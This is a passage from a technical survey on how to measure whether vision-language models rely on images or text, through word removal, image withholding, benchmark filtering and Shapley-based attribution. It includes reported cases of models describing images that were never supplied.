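A second option is to use only the token that carries the content, such as "racket" or "yes". The third is to have the model write a new answer, then measure how similar that answer is to the original. This works even when a company gives users access only to the model's text output.

In a constructed example with invented numbers, a photograph shows two tennis players and the prompt is "Briefly, what is the player in red holding?" The VLM answers "A racket", giving "A" a probability of 0.90 and then "racket" a probability of 0.80. The log-probabilities for this example are totals for both tokens.

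| Words removed | New answer | Probability of "A" | Probability of "racket" after "A" | Fall in log-probability | Fall in probability of "racket" | Fall in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Briefly" | "The player in red is holding a racket." | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.81 | 0 | 0.15 |
| "holding" | "A woman" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| "in red" | "Which player do you mean?" | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

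Each score ranks a different part of the prompt highest. The log-probability drops most when "Briefly" is masked, because the VLM would then start a full sentence, making the short answer unlikely. The key-token score drops most without "holding", which determines what kind of thing the answer names. The similarity score drops most without "in red", because the VLM then outputs a question. Masking "in red" hardly changes the key-token score, which is computed as if the VLM had already written "A".

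Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, makes the same distinction in general terms between scoring the original answer again and generating a new one, which measure different things. Nguyen also warns about the words the model has already written. In an analysis of a text-only model's answers to 120 questions, these earlier words received 29% of the credit for the next token and the user's question received 25%. Because the earlier words came from the question, the 25% figure can understate how much the question mattered. Once a model has written "tennis", the word "racket" is likely under almost any prompt, so a long fixed answer can hide the effect of masking a word in the prompt.

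Nguyen found that the ranking of a prompt's tokens depends on the scale used to score the output. With Integrated Gradients, rankings based on the raw score (logit), probability and log-probability of the same output token had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. But if an analyst removes one word at a time and scores a single token, probability and log-probability always give the same order, because one falls whenever the other does. The order can differ with LIME or Shapley values, which combine results from many altered prompts.

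Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared such scores on text summaries and answers to questions. Log-probability gave clearly different rankings from the similarity measures. It also performed best when they removed the highest-ranked text and measured the effect with several different scores, so they recommend it where it is available. The closest substitute was BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. However, significantly more of the 88 machine-learning practitioners they surveyed thought that BERTScore explained the model's summaries better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the participants could judge only how convincing the highlighting looked.

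Longer answers contain many words that don't describe the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, calculate separate attributions for every generated token, bring them to the same scale and average them, so "the" counts as much as "racket". Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, instead give more weight to words that depend on the image, such as "woman", "floral" and "dress" in "The young woman is wearing a floral dress". This suits a question about visual content, but it would discard the evidence that "Briefly" had shortened the answer.

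The choice of measure should depend on what the analyst wants to explain. The key token suits a yes-or-no question, and log-probability suits a question about exact wording. Similarity suits a question about what the user would have seen, if the analyst turns off random sampling or generates several answers to each prompt.

### Removing words from prompts for images

In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023) investigated which words led Stable Diffusion to generate mostly men for "A respected doctor at the hospital". Deleting "doctor" would have left the ungrammatical "A respected at the hospital", so they used BERT to suggest substitutes for each word in turn. They generated one image for each altered prompt and used CLIP to classify the people as male or female.

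| Word replaced | Share classified as female | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 | |
| "a" | 0.133 | −0.027 |
| "respected" | 0.267 | +0.107 |
| "doctor" | 0.533 | +0.373 |
| "at" | 0.200 | +0.040 |
| "the" | 0.200 | +0.040 |
| "hospital" | 0.000 | −0.160 |

The result for "doctor" is large enough to take seriously, but the others are doubtful. Every share for an altered prompt is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen images per prompt. If the true share of women had stayed at 0.16 when "hospital" was missing, a set of fifteen images would still contain no women about 7% of the time.

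One of BERT's substitutes for "respected" was "female", which puts the property under study into the prompt and may explain some of the increase for "respected". The result also depends on the classifier. The rates that Lin and colleagues report imply that, of 140 generated images, CLIP counted about 33 as female, while another program, DeepFace, counted 13.

Replacing any single word in "the ceo of a fortune 500 company" changed nothing, because the remaining words still led to pictures of men. "Ceo" and "company" received scores only when Lin and colleagues also replaced pairs of words.

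A diffusion model gradually turns random noise, which is determined by a seed, into a picture that fits the prompt. If the analyst changes the prompt and the seed together, either could explain the difference between two pictures. The original and altered prompts should therefore run with the same seeds and settings. The test should use several seeds, because removing a word may change the picture for some seeds and not for others. The standard error of the share of images that show a given feature can be as large as 0.13 with 15 independent images, and as large as 0.025 with 400. Running the original prompt again with a second set of seeds shows how much that share varies when no word changes.

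The result also depends on whether the analyst removes a word before or after the text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), masking the vector of any single word left the picture unaffected. The model could still generate the dog or car named in the prompt even when the vectors of all the words were masked, because the encoder had copied the content into the padding that fills the rest of the prompt. An analyst who masked "dog" at this stage could wrongly conclude that the word was irrelevant.

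*Follow the Flow* (2025) encodes the whole prompt, replaces all but a few of the resulting vectors with padding, and generates a picture to see what the remaining vectors contain. This shows where the encoder stored information, whereas removing a word from the prompt before encoding tests whether the word affects the picture.

Word removal also works on models that edit an existing picture. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) perturbs the words in instructions to models such as Instruct-Pix2Pix and shows each word's influence as a heatmap over the prompt. The original picture and the seeds should stay fixed in such a test.

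### Controls for word removal

The easiest control is to remove the word in several ways. For "left of", the analyst could delete the phrase, replace it with one such as "near" and, with access to the model's internals, block attention to it. As with edited images, the analyst should write down the correct answer to each altered prompt before running it. When the correct answer changes, a change in the VLM's answer may only show that it processed the new question correctly.

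Paraphrases that keep the meaning show how much the model responds to wording alone. *Surprisingly Fragile* (Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues, 2025) reports that paraphrasing questions about images lowered the score of Unified-IO, a multimodal model, from 0.69 to 0.35 on BLEU, which counts words shared with a reference answer. Translating the questions into Russian and back lowered the score only to 0.56. Bad paraphrases probably caused some of the larger drop. For a video of someone repairing an engine, "What mechanism is the person working on?" became "what task is the person in charge of?", which is a different question. The analyst should therefore check each paraphrase by hand. If good paraphrases change the output as much as removing a word does, the word's importance score may reflect little more than the change in wording.

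Function words such as "the" can serve as a baseline, because removing them disturbs the prompt but takes away little information. Removing them can still affect the output. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) found that language models lost accuracy when articles, other common words and punctuation were missing, even when GPT-4o was used to select only those that seemed safe to delete. In the "cheese" example, the word "I" scored 0.829, more than "food" or "favourite". If a content word scores no higher than several function words in the same prompt, its score is weak evidence that it is especially important. Articles are the best choice for this comparison, because prepositions such as "on" and "under" can determine the answer to a spatial question.

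## Taking away the whole image

The most common test of whether a VLM relied on an image is to remove the whole image and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, researchers often conclude that the model made little use of the image, but an unchanged answer is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Unlike erasing an object or masking a word, this test doesn't require the analyst to decide which part to remove, but the analyst still has to choose what the model receives instead.

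### Four different tests

Suppose the question is "Is there a tennis racket in the image?" An analyst can withhold the photograph in at least four ways.

| Condition | What the VLM receives | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The question alone, without visual tokens | The image is missing |
| Blank image | Visual tokens for a black, gray or white picture | "No" |
| Noise | Visual tokens for random pixels | "No", or nothing is recognizable |
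| Unrelated image | Visual tokens for another photograph | Whatever is true of that photograph |

Only the first condition leaves the model without visual input. The other three supply different visual input. For example, "no" is the right answer to a question about a racket when the picture is black. If the model's answer changes from "yes" to "no", it has probably responded to the blackness, so the change doesn't show what it would have answered from the question alone.

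Noise can preserve more of the original input's properties than a blank picture can. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) describes replacing a photograph with pixels drawn at random from a normal distribution that has the photograph's mean and variance in each color channel. The image size, the number of patches and the positions of the visual tokens stay the same, but objects and scenes disappear. The paper leaves open the possibility that some usable signal remains. For example, the average color survives, and a greenish average might still hint at a lawn.

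The conditions can give very different results. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests seven models on a scene with a boy and a girl at a table. The model plays one of them and chooses among four sentences, such as "I prefer mine" and "You prefer yours". An appendix gives the models' accuracy without the proper image.

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
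|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.633 | 0.266 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.657 | 0.633 | 0.391 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.344 | 0.273 | 0.211 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.070 |
| Ovis2-8B | 0.484 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ovis2-4B | 0.023 | 0.070 | 0.312 |

GPT-4o does best with no image and falls almost to the chance level of 0.25 with an unrelated one. Llama 4 Scout shows the reverse order. The scores are all close to multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 trials per condition. If so, differences of up to about 0.12 could easily be noise. Llama's scores differ by no more than that, but GPT-4o's drop is larger.

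GPT-4o's score drops when the image is replaced with an unrelated one, even though the prompt contains all the information needed to pick the right sentence: who is speaking, who is looking at the marked object and who owns it. The unrelated image probably lowers the score because it conflicts with this description. Dong and colleagues take the declines in these conditions as confirmation that visual information contributes to the models' performance, but an unrelated image can lower a model's score even if the original image did nothing to raise it.

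Random choice among the four sentences would be right a quarter of the time, so to score zero, Ovis2-8B must have either stopped choosing among them or systematically chosen wrong ones. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with VLMs used to steer simulated vehicles. One model gave an unusable output for 54 of 144 blank frames but for only one of 144 real frames. The image seemed to have a strong effect when all outputs were counted, but among the usable outputs, the chosen action had no association with the image.

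Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found that attaching a blank image changes many models' behavior on text-only requests, so a blank image is not a neutral substitute for no image.

### Descriptions of images that were never there

Models often fail to point out that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose developers have all since released newer models. On average, each model answered over 60% of the questions as if it had an image, with no sign of uncertainty. The paper calls such an answer a mirage. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on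 a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The rate depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. In another test, they asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, and it reported diseases far more often than normal findings. But they told the model that one image was attached, so it was also accepting a false statement by the user.

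Blank and unrelated images also produce mirages, at different rates. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions from ten domains, including X-rays, documents and video frames. The model answered as if the image supported the question for 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same domain and 23.7% of wrong images from another domain. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because a response that described what a wrong image showed did not count as a mirage, and there is nothing to describe in a black image. The true rates are probably lower, since a comparison with human labels on 420 responses found that only about 60% of those the automatic judge marked as mirages were mirages.

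A mirage does not prove that a model invents its visual evidence in general. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a VLM had to judge whether an image supported a sentence. Given a black picture and a sentence about a man washing dishes, it described a person at a sink and judged the sentence supported. Its accuracy with black pictures was only slightly worse than that of the baseline models, and the paper concludes that the model makes limited use of visual information. But the invented sink shows only what the model does with a black picture, and it may have described the real sink when given the real photograph.

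### Accuracy without images, and what guessing explains

Asadi and colleagues also measured how well models do on standard benchmarks without the images. They define a mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro retained 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the high end.

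The ratio makes no allowance for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that gets 50% right without the image and 80% with it has a mirage score of 62.5%, though coin flips would have produced the 50%. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without images, $a_1$ the accuracy with them and $c$ the accuracy of random choice, a simple correction is

$$\frac{a_0-c}{a_1-c}$$

which gives zero in this example. The correction can be applied to three of the benchmarks, for which Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each model answered correctly without images. The table assumes five options per question for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), and four for MMMU-Pro (academic subjects).

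| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
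| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected figures are still well above zero, so the text of these questions reveals a lot about the answers. They also differ much more between models than the uncorrected figures do. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding images in every combination they tested, but two of these rows are exceptions. Images added about 37 points for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and 40 on MedXpertQA-MM, more than it scored without them.

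Telling a model that the image is missing changes the result again. Asadi and colleagues added a note to GPT-5.1's instructions saying that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, and on MMMU-Pro the model did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two ways of working, and that it can use hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if it had an image. That is possible, but the note also asked the model to write out its reason and contradicted an instruction to answer from the provided image, which may also have affected accuracy. Whatever the cause, a model's accuracy without the image on a given benchmark depends on the prompt.

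It depends even more on the questions. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, replaced images with noise and tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all of which have newer successors. The models still averaged about 95% on questions about ordinary scenes, such as where camels live. On questions about deliberately odd scenes, such as a burning ice cube, the same models did far worse. Since the models and the noise were the same, the difference must come from the questions. (Some of it was built in, because human reviewers had removed odd-scene questions that could be answered by reasoning alone. The scoring also counted any response without a clear choice as option A, which hides refusals.)

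Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with no image input, on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat the leading VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. Because its training questions came from the same benchmark, it could have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. The result is a serious problem for the benchmark, but it can't show whether a VLM given the X-ray uses it.

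### Keeping only the questions that need the image

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Each model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images. B-Clean then removes every question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the rest with images. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

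Lucky guesses account for some of the removals. Three models choosing independently at random would remove $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, of five-option questions and 58% of four-option ones, compared with the 74 to 77% actually removed. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their own collection with five models and removed 61% of the multiple-choice questions, where five random guessers would have removed 70%. They removed 86% of the yes-or-no questions, where random guessers would have removed 97%. Only the result for the other open-ended questions was meaningful, because guessing hardly helps with those. For 17.5% of them, at least one model answered correctly without the image.

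Filtering on the models' own correct answers also changes which questions remain. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard questions (the numbers are invented). From the image, a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly, for a total of 65%. From the text alone, it would get 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. The filter then leaves 10 easy and 40 hard questions, and if success with the image is otherwise unrelated to success without it, accuracy falls to

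$$\frac{10\times0.9+40\times0.4}{50}=50\%$$

The model reads images exactly as well as before. Its score fell because the filter kept mostly hard questions.

GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The model may often have given the same answer it would have given from the text alone, and the filter ensures that all such answers are wrong. That would be evidence that the model relies on text, but it would also make 15.4% a poor estimate of how well the model uses images.

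Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the filtering. An outside model would have an advantage, since nobody removed the questions it could guess. They also report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks. The new gaps are about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to establish an order. The narrowing of the gap on MMMU-Pro, where GPT-5.1 had led by eight points, is harder to attribute to chance.

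### Why the same answer does not mean an unused image

Even a perfect correction for guessing would leave a larger problem, because a run without the image shows only what the model can do with the text, not what it did when it had both. The image and text may be redundant, in which case either could have produced the answer. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim models never use images. Elsewhere they go further, writing that systems whose outputs do not meaningfully shift without visual input "are, by definition, not grounding their reasoning in that input".

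De Curtò and colleagues built a counterexample, an artificial driving policy that was certain to use the pixels, and compared its actions on real and blank frames. The actions differed in only 8.3% of cases because most of the frames were symmetrical, so anyone who looked only at how often the actions matched would have concluded that the policy hardly used its camera. A different statistic, which measured the association between image type and action, did detect the dependence.

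*Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. It labels an answer given with the image as a mirage by comparing it with the answer given without the image, but calls the label a behavioral proxy because the output alone can't show whether the model used the image.

Ahmed and colleagues provide a theory that makes the difficulty clearer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. They compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images, and prove that the difference in their training loss is

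$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\mathcal{L}^{*}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the answer can be predicted from the question, this quantity is close to zero, and training does little to make the model use the image.

The second part of the theory concerns the missing image. Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never determines how a model should respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that would normally accompany such a question:

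$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the missing image, and $\hat p(v\mid q)$ is how likely each image $v$ is, given the question. Statisticians call this way of filling in missing data imputation. Such averaging would explain the alarming diagnoses, since medical images tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy. But the averaging is an assumption, and the proof shows only that training does not determine how the model responds to a missing image.

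If the assumption is right, a mirage is compatible with careful use of the image. The term $p(a\mid q,v)$ describes how the model normally reads a picture, applied here to pictures it might have received. Suppose that 90% of training photographs for "What is the player holding?" show a racket and 10% show an umbrella. Model A reads photographs perfectly and imputes missing ones. Model B ignores photographs and has learned only that the answer is usually "racket". Without an image, both give "racket" a probability of 0.9, so the no-image test cannot distinguish them. A photograph of a player with an umbrella can, because model A answers "umbrella" while model B still gives "racket" a probability of 0.9.

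Comparing accuracy with and without images is more informative, because an average gain shows that the images had some effect. Ahmed and colleagues measured this gain in ten domains with two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama 4 Scout, and three commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The gain ranged from 0.012 on MedXpertQA-MM to 0.773 on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. Medical questions often describe the patient at length, so a model may be able to answer them from the text alone, but it can't guess details such as an invoice number without seeing the document.

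These gains vary with the model and the experimental setup, even on the same benchmark. On MedXpertQA-MM, images added only about one point on average in this experiment, but 40 points for Gemini 3 Pro in Asadi and colleagues' work. Ahmed and colleagues limited most models to 128 tokens of output, which cut off long answers, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images. A small gain can therefore mean that the text was enough, that the model could not interpret the images, or that it ran out of tokens before it could answer.

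### Which condition to use

Researchers should choose the condition to suit their question, as de Curtò and colleagues do in their tests, where each condition has a separate purpose.

| What the analyst wants to know | Condition | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text enough for this answer? | No image, same prompt | Compare with chance, and count refusals separately |
| Does the model report missing evidence? | No image and blank image | Score whether it declines, not whether it is right |
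| Does merely attaching an image matter? | Blank image against no image | A difference can't come from visual content |
| Does recognizable content matter? | Noise with matched color statistics | Noise may also disrupt the model |
| Does this particular image matter? | Similar image with a different correct answer | See whether the answer follows the new image |

The last condition, replacing the image with another, is the strongest test of visual reliance because a model that relies on the image should give a specific new answer, not just a different one. The replacement must suit the question. If the question is what a player is holding and the original photograph shows a racket, the replacement should show another player holding something else. A photograph of a kitchen would leave the question without an answer, and the model's response could then reflect the mismatch. Several replacements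 are better than one. Even so, an answer that follows the new image shows only that the model can use images for this question. The original answer could still have come from the text if the text and the original image supported the same answer.

Passing the blank-image test is weak evidence. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on proper images and on blank ones that it should decline to answer about. The model learned to recognize blank images and produced no mirages for them, but it still produced them for 91.6% of wrong images from the same domain. When they trained it to decline for wrong images as well, that rate fell to 17%, but the model also declined to answer about 22% of valid images. A model trained this way may refuse whenever the image is blank, so a blank image no longer shows what it would have answered from the text.

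Before comparing any two conditions, the analyst should run the original input twice. One of the models that de Curtò and colleagues tested changed its action in 79% of cases when given the identical image again, even at the setting meant to turn off random sampling. It changed its action in 77% of cases when a blank frame replaced the real one, so that figure is not evidence that the model relied heavily on the image.

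## Turning changes in output into heatmaps and percentages

After running a VLM on altered inputs, an analyst combines the outputs into a heatmap or a percentage. The result can depend on what replaces a removed part, how large the units are, how many combinations the analyst samples and how the scores are added up, even when the model, photograph and prompt stay the same.

### A second baseline for the tennis racket

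In the earlier calculation for "Is there a tennis racket?", the text got a credit of 0.35 for the answer "yes" and the image got 0.05, so the text seemed to matter seven times as much. The analyst masked the photograph to represent its absence. Suppose the analyst instead replaces it with a photograph of a tennis court without a racket. Given the question and this new photograph, the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.20, and the other three values stay the same (these numbers are also invented).

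| Parts present | Absent image masked | Absent image replaced by a court |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Question only | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Image only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Image and question | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The Shapley values with the court are

$$\phi_{\text{text}}=\tfrac12[(0.20-0.50)+(0.90-0.50)]=0.05 \qquad \phi_{\text{image}}=\tfrac12[(0.50-0.50)+(0.90-0.20)]=0.35$$

The two credits have swapped, so the image now seems to matter seven times as much as the text. In general, if $q$ is the probability of "yes" for the question with the substitute image, the text gets $(q-0.10)/2$ and the image gets $(0.90-q)/2$. Each time $q$ falls by 0.10, 0.05 of credit moves from the text to the image.

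Both calculations are correct, but they compare the photograph with different things. The masked photograph gives the model no useful visual information, so its answer is a guess based on the wording. The court is a scene for which "no" is the right answer, and the low probability of "yes" shows that the model can distinguish the two scenes. Reporting that the image supplied 12.5% or 87.5% of the credit is therefore incomplete unless the analyst says what the photograph was compared with.

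### How MM-SHAP calculates a percentage

MM-SHAP, the method of Parcalabescu and Frank, calculates such percentages from many small units instead of two. It estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every text token and image patch, with mask tokens and black patches as baselines. Then it adds up the absolute values for the $n_T$ text tokens and the $n_I$ patches separately:

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}|\phi_j| \qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j=1}^{n_I}|\phi_j| \qquad \text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

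T-SHAP is the text's share, and the rest is the image's share. The software cuts the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer, so that text and image have similar numbers of units. A typical caption and photograph need about 81 runs, which take two to fifteen seconds depending on the model.

Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute values because they want to know whether a unit is active, whichever direction it moves the output. In one of their examples, a caption wrongly mentions a keyboard. The word "keyboard" lowered the matching score of ALBEF, a VLM from 2021, but raised the scores of CLIP and LXMERT. MM-SHAP counts the word's effect as use of the text in all three cases, although only ALBEF's score moved in the right direction.

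The method also doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct. If a model misreads a photograph and answers wrongly, removing the photograph can't lower its accuracy on that question, so an accuracy-based score would make the image look unused. A similar problem arises in image–caption matching, where a model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably still reject it without the photograph.

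The table gives the text's percentage share for some of the models that Parcalabescu and Frank tested in 2022. VQA contains questions about photographs, MSCOCO contains photographs with captions, and VALSE tests whether models detect a changed phrase in a caption.

| Model | VQA | MSCOCO, right caption | MSCOCO, random caption | VALSE, right caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 51.5 | 35.5 | 62.8 | 41.9 |
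| CLIP | – | 50.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 |
| ALBEF, tuned on MSCOCO | – | 63.4 | 54.3 | 60.9 |
| ALBEF, tuned on VQA | 66.7 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |

They conclude that CLIP is balanced, LXMERT leans toward the image and ALBEF leans toward the text. But LXMERT's text share rose by 27 points when random captions replaced the right ones, so its lean toward the image isn't a fixed property of the model. The evidence that CLIP is balanced is also weaker than it looks, because the image and text have similar numbers of units, and scores made up entirely of random error would therefore give a share near 50% too.

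### Why earlier studies disagreed about LXMERT

With *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Anette Frank hoped to settle a contradiction between two earlier studies. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Stella Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) had found that VLMs depended more on images, while *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) had found that they depended more on text. LXMERT was the only model both studies tested.

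Frank and colleagues hid words in captions and regions in photographs and had five models predict what was missing. When they replaced all the image regions with an average vector, word prediction became up to 25% worse. When they replaced the whole caption with mask tokens, the error in predicting a region's object class rose by only 1 to 10%, and LXMERT was the least affected. However, the classes counted as correct came from an automatic object detector, whose labels were much noisier than Frank and colleagues expected. They suspect the models ignored the captions because captions did little to help predict such noisy labels.

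In the other study, Gat and colleagues replaced either the image or the question with one from a randomly chosen example and measured the loss of accuracy. LXMERT answered 69.0% of questions correctly with the proper inputs, 36.5% with a random image and 27.4% with a random question, so the image scores 32.5 and the question 41.6. Most of the gap comes from open questions, where the image scored 44.1 and the question 57.4. On yes-or-no questions the scores were almost equal, at 20.7 and 21.5. A random open question usually calls for a different kind of answer, so the original answer becomes very unlikely however well the model uses the image.

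Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the contradiction to the use of performance as a measure. That is a weakness of both studies, but because they share it, it can't by itself explain their opposite conclusions. The studies differed in the task and in what replaced the removed input.

| Study | Task | Replacement | Result for LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | Predicting hidden words and regions | Average vector or mask tokens | Image matters more |
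| Gat and colleagues | Answering questions | Input from another example | Question matters more |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Matching captions (VALSE) | Black patches and mask tokens | 41.9% text |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Answering questions (VQA) | Black patches and mask tokens | 51.5% text |

Parcalabescu and Frank side with the study that favored images, citing the 41.9%, but that figure is for matching captions. For answering questions, the task that Gat and colleagues used, Parcalabescu and Frank's own method puts LXMERT near the middle. *SHAPE* (2022) also points out that taking an input from another example changes the distribution of the data as well as removing information, so the score of Gat and colleagues partly measures how strongly images and questions are correlated in the dataset.

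Even the final step, dividing each score by the model's accuracy, can change how models rank. Of the four models that Gat and colleagues tested on the main VQA dataset, LMH had the lowest image score, 26.4, and LXMERT had the highest. Because LMH was also the least accurate, the division moved it to first place with 48.6%, ahead of LXMERT with 47.2%.

### Percentages for generated answers

In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank extended MM-SHAP to models that generate text. With $\phi_j^t$ as the Shapley value of input unit $j$ for output token $t$, the scaling and averaging over the $T$ output tokens are

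$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|} \qquad \phi_j=\frac1T\sum_t r_j^t$$

The text's share is calculated from the averaged values as before. Prompts are longer than captions, so most photographs are now divided into 36 patches instead of 16. The table shows the text's share for four seven-billion-parameter models on 100 VQA questions, both when they answered and when they explained their answers.

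| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these models rely heavily on text, though they rely more on the image when explaining their answers than when giving them. But an answer can depend on the image even when the text's share is high. When the same models chose between a correct caption and an unfitting one for MSCOCO photographs, they were right 99 to 100% of the time, and the text's share was 87 to 96%. If both captions were plausible, as captions of two different photographs usually are, a model without the image would be right only about half the time. The models would therefore have needed the image to reach this accuracy, even though its share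 was at most 13%.

One likely reason is that the text also determines the form of the answer. The prompt for this task lists the captions as A and B and ends with an opening bracket, which the model should follow with a letter. If the software hides parts of that prompt, the model may not produce a letter, and the software then credits the text with this effect as well as with any information it carries about the photograph.

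The scaling can also magnify random error. After "The player is holding", the word "a" may be nearly certain whatever the software hides, so the Shapley values for "a" are all close to zero and consist largely of random error. Dividing them by their small total gives this error as much weight as the values for "racket".

Averaging before taking absolute values also lets scores cancel. Suppose a word in the prompt scores +0.3 for one output token and −0.3 for the next, while a patch scores +0.1 for both. The word's average is zero and the patch's is 0.1. Scores have more chances to cancel in long explanations than in one-word answers, which may explain some of the drop in the text's share. Parcalabescu and Frank call whether to average an open question and say they can't certify that averaging is better than the alternatives.

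### Random error counted as credit

Adding up absolute values creates a further problem when the Shapley values are estimates. Suppose a photograph is cut into 100 patches, none of which affects the answer, and the prompt has ten words that each contribute 0.05. Because the software samples only some of the combinations, each estimate has a random error, here with a standard deviation of 0.01.

Positive and negative errors would largely cancel in an ordinary sum. In a sum of absolute values they can't, because every error counts as positive. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that the absolute values of SHAP estimates follow a folded normal distribution, a bell curve with its negative half flipped onto the positive side. If the true value is zero and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the average is

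$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\phi_j|=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8\,\sigma$$

The 100 patches therefore add up to about 100 × 0.008 = 0.80. The words add up to 0.50, since errors this small rarely change their sign. The image's share is

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.50}\approx61\%$$

although the model didn't use the image. With 400 patches and the same error in each, the share would be about 86%.

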